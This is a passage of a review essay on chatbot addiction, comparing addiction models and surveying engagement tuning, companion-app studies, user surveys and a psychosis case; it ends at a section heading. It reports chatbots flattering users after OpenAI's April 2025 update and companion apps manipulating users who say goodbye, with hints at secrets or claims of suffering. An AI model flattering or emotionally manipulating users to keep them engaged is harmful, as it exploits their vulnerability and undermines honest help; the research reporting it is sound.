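Wunsch, Mount and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Affective States Are Not Detected in Rats*, tested whether craving can grow without a lasting low mood. For six hours a day over ten days, rats could poke their noses into a hole to get a dose of the opioid oxycodone, while other rats could get only salt water. Craving grew during abstinence. The oxycodone rats poked the hole more after 40 days than on the first day, although it no longer delivered the drug. But they were no more anxious than the salt-water rats in an open arena or a raised maze, and no less interested in other rats or sugar water.

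With only six to ten rats per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in mood. Wunsch and colleagues also think the rats may have taken too little oxycodone to develop a lasting negative state, and they accept that such states contribute to relapse in people. Still, craving can seemingly grow without a large drop in mood, which is easier to explain with incentive sensitisation.

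Robinson and Berridge also reinterpret some of the best evidence for the allostatic model. Koob thinks blockers of the stress chemical CRF reduce drug use by relieving distress. But pleasant food also releases CRF in the amygdala, and stimulating CRF there or in the nucleus accumbens can make rats pursue rewards more. The rats don't avoid this stimulation and may even seek it out, so it doesn't seem to distress them. A CRF blocker could therefore reduce drug use by reducing wanting directly. CRF's effect on wanting might also explain why some people relapse after happy but stressful events such as a promotion.

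Brain scans are ambiguous too. The low number of D2 receptors in people with addictions suggests a weakened reward system, but the same people often show unusually strong brain responses to drug cues. Both findings could be right if the dopamine system is underactive most of the time but overreacts to cues.

Many addictions probably involve both processes. Opioid withdrawal makes drug cues more attractive, so feeling bad can increase wanting. *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement* traces positive and negative reinforcement to different groups of brain cells, and suggests that opioids may be more addictive than stimulants because they engage both. Negative reinforcement alone might not be enough to sustain drug use. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* also combines cue-triggered wanting with withdrawal and opponent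 processes in a single account of addiction.

### Opioids and addictions without a drug

Most of the original evidence for incentive sensitisation came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine. Some critics argue that the theory doesn't cover opioids. Rats keep taking heroin after researchers damage their dopamine systems, and two brain-scan studies found that opioids released no measurable dopamine in people dependent on heroin.

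Robinson and Berridge reply that the damage was too small. Animals can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80–90% of their dopamine, but one of these experiments destroyed only 17% and another 50–70%. Larger losses reduced opioid use in some studies. The people in the two scan studies had taken methadone, another opioid, 24 hours earlier, so tolerance may have hidden any sensitisation. Two other scan studies, of people not dependent on opioids, did find dopamine release.

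These are reasonable answers, and many animal experiments show that opioids raise dopamine and that repeated doses of morphine can sensitise dopamine release. But Robinson and Berridge know of no experiment that has tested for this sensitisation in people. They also concede that experiments in which animals give themselves opioids don't establish whether motivation grows through sensitisation or withdrawal. The theory probably applies to opioids, but the case is weaker than for cocaine.

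Robinson and Berridge did not originally intend their theory to cover behavioural addictions. They now think that some people are so prone to sensitisation that repeated experience with gambling, food or sex can produce it without any drug. Brain scans show stronger responses to the relevant cues in compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour than in other people. However, as with the D2 findings in gamblers, the difference may have existed before the compulsive behaviour began.

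Patients with Parkinson's disease provide better evidence of cause and effect. Some of their medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or internet use. Some patients also crave more and more of their dopamine medication, though they don't like it more than other patients do. Changing the dopamine system can therefore create a behavioural addiction. But medicine caused the change in these cases, so they don't show that a behaviour alone can change the dopamine system in the same way.

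The allostatic account has a similar gap. *Addiction spectrum disorder* argues that people with behavioural addictions, like those with drug addictions, act mainly to escape negative feelings, partly because unpleasant events generally attract more attention and leave stronger memories than pleasant ones. That may be true, but it doesn't show that gambling or chatting lowers a person's mood.

### What each model predicts for chatbot users

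Neither model was designed for chatbots, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They are based on the assumption that conversations can affect the brain's reward systems in something like the way drugs do.

A widening gap between wanting and liking is not enough to establish incentive sensitisation, because the allostatic model can also explain it. In that model, users can enjoy each session less while wanting it more because they need it to feel normal. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to measure mood between sessions as well as wanting and liking. One month-long chatbot trial recorded wanting and liking separately. Incentive sensitisation is the better explanation if wanting rises while mood and enjoyment hold steady, whereas the allostatic model fits better if mood falls first.

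Heavy use can make people unhappy in ordinary ways, for example if they lose sleep or friends, so low mood that appears only after use has increased isn't evidence against incentive sensitisation.

Short breaks are also hard to interpret. After a few days without the chatbot, a user might want it more because their mood is at its lowest or because tolerance no longer masks their sensitisation. The allostatic model predicts that after several months, the user's mood will have mostly recovered and their desire for the chatbot will have weakened as it did. Under incentive sensitisation, a familiar cue could still set off a strong urge then, even if the user feels well.

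In the table, "shared" marks predictions that both models make and that therefore can't decide between them.

| What to observe | Allostatic model | Incentive-sensitisation theory | Can it decide between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment during use | Falls if the amount stays the same; more use can hide the fall | Stays the same or falls, while wanting rises | Only if enjoyment of a fixed amount holds steady, which favours incentive sensitisation |
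| Mood between sessions | Falls before use rises | Need not fall; urges come in bursts, often after cues | Yes |
| Freely chosen amount | Rises, to make up for lower mood and weaker effects | Rises, because cues trigger stronger wanting | No: shared |
| Reaction to sudden loss | Craving, with mood below its level before the person first used a chatbot | Craving, especially around cues; mood need not fall below its old level | Craving is shared; the drop in mood is not |
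| Return after long abstinence | Likely, especially while mood is still low or under stress | Likely, even in a good mood, after meeting a cue | Return is shared; the mood beforehand may help to decide |
| Effect of breaks | A short break may increase wanting; a long one restores most of the lost mood and weakens wanting | A short break may increase wanting; cues can still trigger it after a long one | Short breaks are shared; long ones can decide |
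| Who is affected | A vulnerable minority, mainly people with long sessions and little time to recover | A vulnerable minority, possibly including people who use it in short, intense bursts | The minority is shared; the pattern of use is not |

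## How chatbots are tuned for engagement

The addiction models describe what happens to someone who keeps taking the same drug, but companies keep changing their chatbots, partly in response to what users do. A user answers a message, gives it a thumbs-up, closes the app or comes back the next morning. The company records some of these actions and uses them to adjust the model or the app around it. Users then react to the new version, and the company records that too.

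The outcome of this loop depends on which actions the company rewards. It can train the model on people's ratings of single replies, or on measures of engagement, such as how long they chat and whether they return. It can also change only the interface.

### Training on ratings of single replies

People tend to give high ratings to replies that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and endorses whatever they think or have done.

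This happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

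Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It also had encouraging results from an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with everyone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that, according to four employees, users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits therefore seem to have influenced which version OpenAI released, and a company can optimise for engagement by choosing among finished models in this way even if it never trains a model on return visits.

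In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time. That is a serious omission if chatbots can be addictive, because a rating of one reply can't reveal tolerance or a growing urge to use the product.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy makes people want to return to a chatbot. The researchers first asked 11 models for advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Even when members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

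In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or criticised it. People who got the sycophantic version trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues call this dependence, but they measured only what people intended to do after one short conversation. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the 13% may therefore come from people avoiding a chatbot that had just criticised them. In another experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply, and sycophancy again made people more willing to return. A warmer, more human-like tone made no significant difference. Agreement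 seems to attract people whether they think it comes from a person or a chatbot.

### Training on engagement itself

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, tuned its chatbot directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers further trained a language model on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the second model scored highest.

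This made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the scoring model with a chatbot that had none. The table shows the percentage changes.

| What the scoring model predicted | Length of conversations | Share of replies users asked to regenerate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
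| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in users returning. A company can therefore increase either hours of use or loyalty without increasing the other nearly as much.

Meta has since built a much larger system for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used these predictions to select training examples. The examples included short and long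 conversations because Meta wanted to make a good first impression as well as retain "power users".

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. Seven increased engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. The other, version 12, reduced active users' engagement by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations. Meta had optimised too hard for the reward model's predictions, which no longer matched users' behaviour.

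A week is long enough to measure whether people use a new version more, but too short to measure how several months of use affects them. An addictive chatbot and one that is simply better company could both pass Meta's test.

Slingshot AI took a different approach with its mental health chatbot, Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things about a user's later behaviour, such as whether they would return, agree with Ash or gain an insight. They used different combinations of these predictions to choose Ash's replies to simulated users.

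Choosing the replies that seemed most likely to bring the user back raised the predicted return rate by only 0.78 percentage points. A return visit is so far removed from any single reply that it gives little guidance on which to pick. Choosing replies that users would agree with raised the rate by 1.47 points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from a mixture of 26 signals. A company that only wants people to come back could therefore end up with a sycophantic chatbot by accident, because agreement is easier to target and also raises the return rate.

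When Zhu and colleagues rewarded agreement, the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. Researchers who infer people's mood from chat logs could easily mistake reduced disclosure for improved mood.

Slingshot gave real users a version trained on the mixture, which included signs of benefit to the user as well as return visits. The test ran for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insights, though language models judged this from the users' messages. So a company can tune for return visits and also improve other measures, at least over a few weeks.

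### Interface design and replies to goodbyes

Some changes affect how much people use a chatbot without improving its replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Meta let its characters send unrequested pictures whenever the model predicted that a picture would enrich the conversation.

Companion apps also have an unusual chance to keep users from leaving, because some users say goodbye first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chats. The study then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 trials per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it was leaving.

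In five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. In some, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at a secret, claimed that it would suffer or role-played grabbing the user's arm. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none.

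We can't tell from these figures whether the companies intended the behaviour. A model can learn clingy dialogue from fiction or users' role-play. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its maker had published a method for maximising engagement, so a manipulative goodbye isn't a reliable sign of engagement training.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people on average stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion replied that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies had smaller effects. Curiosity explained part of the increase and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment explained none of it. About three-quarters of the people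 who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

Incentive-sensitisation theory is about wanting that grows with repeated use, so it doesn't explain why people stayed longer in a single conversation without enjoying it more, even though this might look like wanting without liking. A follow-up experiment found the same effect after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. It probably works like a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode.

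Manipulation can also drive people away. Participants who read a coercive or needy goodbye were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, even though it was the best at keeping people in the conversation. A company that tested these messages on its users would probably keep that one and drop the rest.

### Which products are engagement-optimised

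People often describe AI companions in general as engagement-optimised, but the evidence varies a lot between products.

| Product | Evidence | Engagement-optimised? |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Chai Research chose replies that would keep users chatting | Documented for 2023 |
| Meta's AI characters | Meta trained and selected models to increase engagement | Documented for 2024–25 |
| Ash | Slingshot trained it on return visits together with signs of benefit to users | Documented, with other goals |
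| ChatGPT | OpenAI trained it on user ratings and tracks return visits, which seem to have influenced the April 2025 release | Partly documented |
| Replika, Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz | They often respond manipulatively to goodbyes, and their makers earn more when people use them more | Assumed |

The assumption in the last row may well be right, because a company that sells subscriptions or advertising has an obvious reason to keep people using its app. But that motive isn't evidence of how the company trained its model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They mention engagement-focused design as a concern about chatbots in general, which is also little evidence of how Character.AI trained its own. Any harm found in Character.AI users could have come from something other than engagement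 tuning.

OpenAI has taken some steps in the other direction. After the April update, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process. In August 2025 it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and released GPT-5, which validated users less. OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested the reminders months earlier, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that OpenAI shelved the idea until reports of severe effects on users appeared.

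OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that OpenAI does not measure success by time spent. The company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return to a product because it is useful, but they can also return because they are unable to give it up.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a friendlier personality. The loop had started to work against the safety measures, because users who missed the old behaviour complained and the company was tracking how many people came back. The MIT researchers found that GPT-5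 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

### Do replies work like a slot machine?

A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the research, rewards on this schedule make behaviour more persistent than rewards after a fixed number of responses. The behaviour also takes longer to die out once the rewards stop.

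Some of a chatbot's rewards are unpredictable. Users can't predict how good the next reply will be or when one of Meta's characters will send a picture. The button that regenerates a reply is the feature most like a slot machine's lever, because users can press it repeatedly in the hope of a better reply.

Other rewards are predictable, because most replies arrive within seconds and are agreeable. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identifies instant and agreeable replies as design features that contribute to addiction.

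Chai's results are hard to reconcile with the slot-machine account. All three scoring models reduced the share of regenerated replies by about 8% and increased the number of people still active a month later. If people came back for the gamble of regenerating replies, we would expect an app with less of it to lose users.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, so top ratings were far more frequent than payouts on a slot machine. Scoring replies by their chance of getting at least three stars made conversations about 10% longer. Scoring them by their chance of getting four stars made conversations only 1% longer, which was within the margin of error. Users seem to have cared more about avoiding bad replies than about getting an occasional excellent one.

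This evidence is indirect. Star ratings may not capture what people value most, and one moving reply a week could matter more than a hundred pleasant ones. De Freitas and colleagues showed that withholding information keeps people chatting, but they tested this tactic in a single conversation, not on a schedule of unpredictable rewards.

A direct test would compare two chatbots whose replies are equally good on average, but one is consistent and the other erratic. Researchers could measure which one people return to more often, and how long they keep using each one after both get worse. The experiments by Chai, Meta, and De Freitas and colleagues did not separate unpredictability from quality in this way, so the slot-machine claim remains a hypothesis.

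### A drug that changes with its user

The first problem with comparing chatbots to drugs is that in both addiction models, only the user changes, not the drug. Drug makers can alter their products too, but a chatbot can change from one conversation to the next.

A chatbot's developer updates its model for everyone, based on what users in general respond to. The chatbot can also remember what a particular user has told it and adjust its replies accordingly. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

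Changes made by the company or the user can offset boredom. Meta's annotators flag replies that repeat the same phrases so that the company can train the chatbot to avoid them. A user who is tired of one character can also talk to another. A drug user who is losing interest can switch drugs or take more, but the drug itself won't become more interesting in response.

The simple calculation used earlier to illustrate the allostatic model can't account for this kind of improvement. There, the first dose is d = T/A, the feeling the user wants divided by the effect per unit. If a company makes its chatbot 25% more rewarding, A rises from 1 to 1.25, and with T at 10, the user needs 8 units instead of 10. Later doses are also smaller, by a fifth if the opposing reaction becomes 25% stronger too, and by more if it doesn't. The calculation therefore predicts that making the product more rewarding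 will reduce its use.

Chai and Meta found that people used their improved chatbots more. In one of Chai's tests, conversations became about 50% longer. For an increase of that size, from 10 units to 15, T would have to rise from 10 to 18.75 if A rose to 1.25. So if engagement tuning makes conversations more rewarding, it must also do something else that increases use.

People may raise their target because better conversations lead them to expect more. Another possibility is that the app provides more cues, such as unprompted pictures or hints at a secret. A third is that users come to want the conversations more, as incentive-sensitisation theory predicts. A month-long trial, discussed later, measured a rise in wanting among users of relationship-seeking models, which invite a personal bond.

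People may also use a chatbot more after an update because it has improved, just as they spend longer on a good novel than on a bad one. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that people stop once they reach a certain feeling, as a smoker might after getting enough nicotine. Many people probably don't use chatbots like that. Rising use after an update is therefore weak evidence of addiction, even when the company designed the update to increase use.

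Researchers can separate these explanations more easily if the chatbot stays the same. If extra cues are responsible, use should fall when the cues disappear. If repeated use increases wanting, wanting should keep growing over several weeks with an unchanged model.

An unchanged model would also make tolerance easier to detect. Suppose a user gets slightly less out of the same kind of reply each week, while the company improves the replies by about the same amount. The user's enjoyment would stay steady, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the user had not developed tolerance. A bad update could cause the opposite error, because enjoyment would fall even though the user hadn't changed.

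Novelty may also make a lowered emotional baseline more likely. In the allostatic model, the baseline can recover during time away from the chatbot, and boredom gives people a reason to take that time. A company that keeps its chatbot interesting could remove those breaks without making any single conversation more harmful.

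## Addiction symptoms in user reports and questionnaires

Many people who worry about their chatbot use call it an addiction. To see how closely their experiences resemble other addictions, researchers have used lists of symptoms to sort users' posts and design questionnaires. One widely used list comes from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who in 2005 described six components of behavioural addiction: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse.

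### Teenagers on a Character.AI forum

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues looked for the six components in 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum (*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 2025). The posts came from 291 users who appeared, from what they wrote, to be aged 13 to 17. The table gives the most common sign of each component. Some posts contained several signs.

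| Component | Meaning | Most common sign | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use harms the person's relationships, work or goals, or they wish they could stop | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 |
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts and life | Attachment to a character | 43 |
| Withdrawal | Distress when the person cuts down or stops | Distress or anger about changes to the app | 22 |
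| Relapse | Returning to the old pattern after trying to quit | Quitting and coming back | 15 |
| Mood modification | Using the activity to change how one feels | Chatting to feel better | 13 |
| Tolerance | Needing more for the same effect | Casual use that became serious | 13 |

All six components appeared, but the researchers had selected posts that were likely to contain them. They searched the forum for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "unhealthy", which produced about 6,000 posts. A language model then picked out the posts that seemed to be by teenagers, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand. The forum has more than 2.5 million members, most of whom had no reason to write such a post, so we can't use these counts to estimate how common any symptom is among users.

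The posts about conflict are the best evidence of addiction, which requires lost control and serious harm. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and another 40 described putting the app ahead of everything else. One teenager skipped classes to use it, and another skipped meals and slept badly. These accounts are self-reported, but people writing anonymously to ask strangers for help have little reason to exaggerate.

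The evidence for tolerance is much weaker. Only five posts described an increase in use. In one of them, a teenager was surprised by 89 hours of screen time in a week, but a single week's total doesn't show that use had risen, let alone that conversations had become less satisfying. Another teenager began using the app every day after starting to become depressed. This fits the allostatic model's prediction that low mood comes before heavy use, but nothing in the post suggests that the chatbot caused the depression.

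Most of the posts counted as withdrawal were about updates that removed or restricted features. Some of these users were grieving for a character, but others may simply have disliked a worse product. Only five posts described thinking about the app after quitting. One of these teenagers felt they had abandoned their characters. People who quit smoking don't usually feel this kind of guilt, so it seems more like the end of a relationship than drug withdrawal. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the posts to an addiction model may have oversimplified the teenagers' feelings.

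Two of the same researchers later grouped posts by topic instead. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. Dependence was still a major theme, but so were comfort, identity, roleplay and privacy. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial. The researchers again favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so this larger sample doesn't show how common these feelings are either.

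### Friends, lovers and coaches

For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots, without selecting for addiction words. A language model found 8,207 passages in which users described an exchange with an AI companion. For each exchange, it also identified the chatbot's role and any of Griffiths's six components. The most common roles were friend (36% of exchanges), romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%).

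Mood modification was the most common sign overall and appeared in 38% of exchanges with chatbot romantic partners. Salience appeared in 29% of those exchanges and in 32% of exchanges with "soulmates", though there were only about 140 exchanges with soulmates. Conflict was more common with coaches (25%) than with friends (17%), which is surprising because users valued coaches for practical help. Perhaps people ask coaches about trouble at work or at home, and the model misclassified some of it as harm caused by the chatbot.

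Agarwal and colleagues count some fairly mild exchanges as signs of addiction. One user sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and unable to concentrate at work. They count this as both mood modification and salience, but most people have been distracted at work by a message from someone they fancy. Their definition of mood modification includes seeking comfort or excitement, so it would also cover watching a film for either reason.

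Agarwal and colleagues also relabelled tolerance as "attachment to chatbot". They defined it as needing more interaction to get the same effect, but the example they gave the model was a user who had grown attached to a character and talked to him every day. A model that follows this example will count fondness as tolerance. The 15% of exchanges with romantic partners that showed this sign are therefore weak evidence that the conversations had lost any of their effect.

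The two studies aren't fully independent, because the examples of all six signs in the model's instructions closely match posts quoted in the study of teenagers. The instructions therefore directed the model to find more of what that study had already found. Agarwal and colleagues checked a sample of 40 exchanges and found that the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate compared with human labels. But people and the model could agree on the labels even if the definitions of the signs were too broad.

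### How questionnaires build in their answers

Researchers can give questionnaires to people who have never complained about a chatbot, which avoids one weakness of forum posts. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, almost all of them surveys. Most were cross-sectional, more than half recruited college or university students, and 17 were done in China.

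Researchers disagreed about what they were measuring. In 2025, one team wrote that AI dependence was now recognised as a form of behavioural addiction, while another argued that dependence generally does not become as severe as addiction. One study of "problematic use" was about cheating and plagiarism. Because the questions in a survey often didn't match its stated subject, Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the results by what each survey had actually asked about. This produced three strands:

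| Strand | What it covers | What tends to accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Use that resembles a behavioural addiction | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem |
| Cognitive reliance | Letting AI replace one's own skills | Academic stress, trust in AI, weaker skills |
| Emotional dependence | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the chatbot as warm and reliable |

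A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening could both count as dependent on AI, although they have little else in common. Addiction models are most relevant to compulsive use and emotional dependence. Loneliness is associated with both, but a cross-sectional survey can't show whether it leads to chatbot use, results from it, or both.

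These differences make prevalence figures hard to interpret. Vasiliu cites a study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 students in Zimbabwe showed addictive patterns. About 1,200 fewer adolescents took part in the second round of the Chinese study, so some of the rise may reflect who dropped out. Neither study estimated addiction to AI companions specifically, since students also use AI for coursework.

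A questionnaire based on drug or gambling criteria is also somewhat circular, because it can detect only the symptoms those criteria name. For example, a researcher would count agreement with the statement "I need to spend more and more time with my chatbot to feel satisfied" as tolerance. That would be correct if the same conversation no longer cheers the person up. But they might also agree because their story with a character has become more involved, because the company has improved the chatbot, or because they recently lost a friend and have more evenings to fill.

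Users answering a single question about tolerance have to judge it from memory, with no fixed amount to compare it against. Researchers also disagree about whether tolerance should be a criterion for behavioural addictions.

Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, infer tolerance from even less evidence. They point out that ChatGPT can absorb users so fully that they lose track of time, and link this to tolerance and to conflict with other priorities. Losing track of time can cause conflict, for example when someone misses dinner. But a person who is still absorbed after three hours has not shown tolerance, which would mean needing more use to get the same effect.

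Some questionnaire items also require people to work out causes. For example, people may be asked whether they have lost interest in activities they used to enjoy "due to using AI chatbots". Loss of interest is a common symptom of depression, so someone who became depressed and then started using a chatbot would have to judge which one caused it. Users may not know, but the answer would matter a great deal for the allostatic model, in which repeated use makes other pleasures less rewarding.

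A questionnaire can do well on standard tests and still have these problems. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which researchers developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults, gives similar results when the same people take it twice, and its items are consistent with one another. People who score higher also tend to spend more time on ChatGPT and to be more depressed. These results show that the scale measures something consistently, but a scale that measured unhappiness among heavy users could pass the same tests.

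### When people call themselves dependent

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared existing dependence scales with people's own sense of dependence. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent. Yet on every dependence scale, even these 74 disagreed with the statements overall. Their median answer was the lowest possible both on whether they would be unable to bear losing access to chatbots and on whether they had tried and failed to cut down.

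People who felt more dependent did tend to score higher on the scales. For example, the 74 were more likely than the other participants to feel uneasy without a chatbot, but their median answer was still on the "disagree" side.

Participants used "dependence" to mean turning to a chatbot habitually, using it to save time and letting it do their thinking. Some worried that they were losing skills. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn things on their own, and another found it hard to make a decision without first consulting one. Those who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not significantly longer.

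Milton and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink the scales and start from what users experience. That would help if the scales are meant to measure dependence in the everyday sense. But the survey's wording may explain the mismatch more simply. Participants read that dependence can be harmless, as when people depend on glasses to see. Someone with this example in mind could sensibly call themselves dependent and then reject statements about unbearable loss. The scale scores may have correctly indicated that most of these people were not addicted.

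The study also provides little evidence about AI companions, because only five of the 74 people in it used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. A scale that doesn't suit people who use ChatGPT to plan their week might work better for people who are in love with a chatbot character.

### A case of psychosis

Psychiatrists have also described patients who became seriously ill while using chatbots heavily. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) report on a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. About a year before she sought treatment, she started discussing her unhappy marriage with a chatbot. At first she felt better and more understood. Over several months her use grew from occasional chats to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked to her husband less.

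The chatbot's replies began to seem uncannily like what she wanted to hear from her husband. She concluded that he was secretly writing them, and later that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Doctors ruled out drugs and neurological disease as causes and treated her with antipsychotic medication and psychotherapy. She also got more sleep, learned how chatbots work and used the chatbot less. Her symptoms faded over the following weeks.

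Treuer and Incze suggest that behavioural addiction is a useful framework for cases like this, and that rising use may reflect something like tolerance. But the woman's marriage was getting worse as her use increased, which gave her another reason to seek comfort. They don't mention any withdrawal when she cut down. Neither addiction model predicts that someone will come to believe her husband is writing a chatbot's messages.

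The chatbot may still have contributed to her illness by keeping her awake, agreeing with her or taking the place of people who would have challenged her beliefs. But she was also under pressure to return to a demanding job and was caring for a two-year-old who was often ill. Treuer and Incze accept that an emerging psychosis may lead people to chatbots rather than the reverse. The doctors changed several things at once, so her recovery doesn't show which changes mattered. Doctors can learn of a possible danger from one case, but not how often it occurs or whether the chatbot caused it.

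### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that ChatGPT use should not be called an addiction because there is too little evidence that it harms people or leaves them unable to function. Researchers who start from a list of addiction symptoms risk treating ordinary enthusiasm as an illness.

Yankouskaya and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that ChatGPT might be addictive, because it gives people personal attention and approval for much less effort than a human relationship takes. But they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour and set aside formal diagnostic criteria. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since people can rely on ChatGPT too much without having a clinical disorder.

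Others reply to the critics that real problems could go undiagnosed if doctors dismiss the idea of chatbot addiction. Vasiliu warns against treating normal behaviour as a disorder but urges clinicians to watch for distress, loss of control and trouble functioning. That seems sensible, because a teenager who skips classes to talk to a chatbot and can't stop needs help whether or not the problem has a diagnosis.

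Critics are right that nobody has established a clinical addiction to ChatGPT, but the posts about Character.AI show that some users suffer and describe their experience as addiction. It is unknown how many do, because the studies either selected people who were struggling or used scales with different criteria. The posts and scales also can't show why these users find it hard to stop, since a lowered baseline, stronger wanting and loneliness could each lead someone to write the same post.

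## What a month of daily conversations did to liking and wanting

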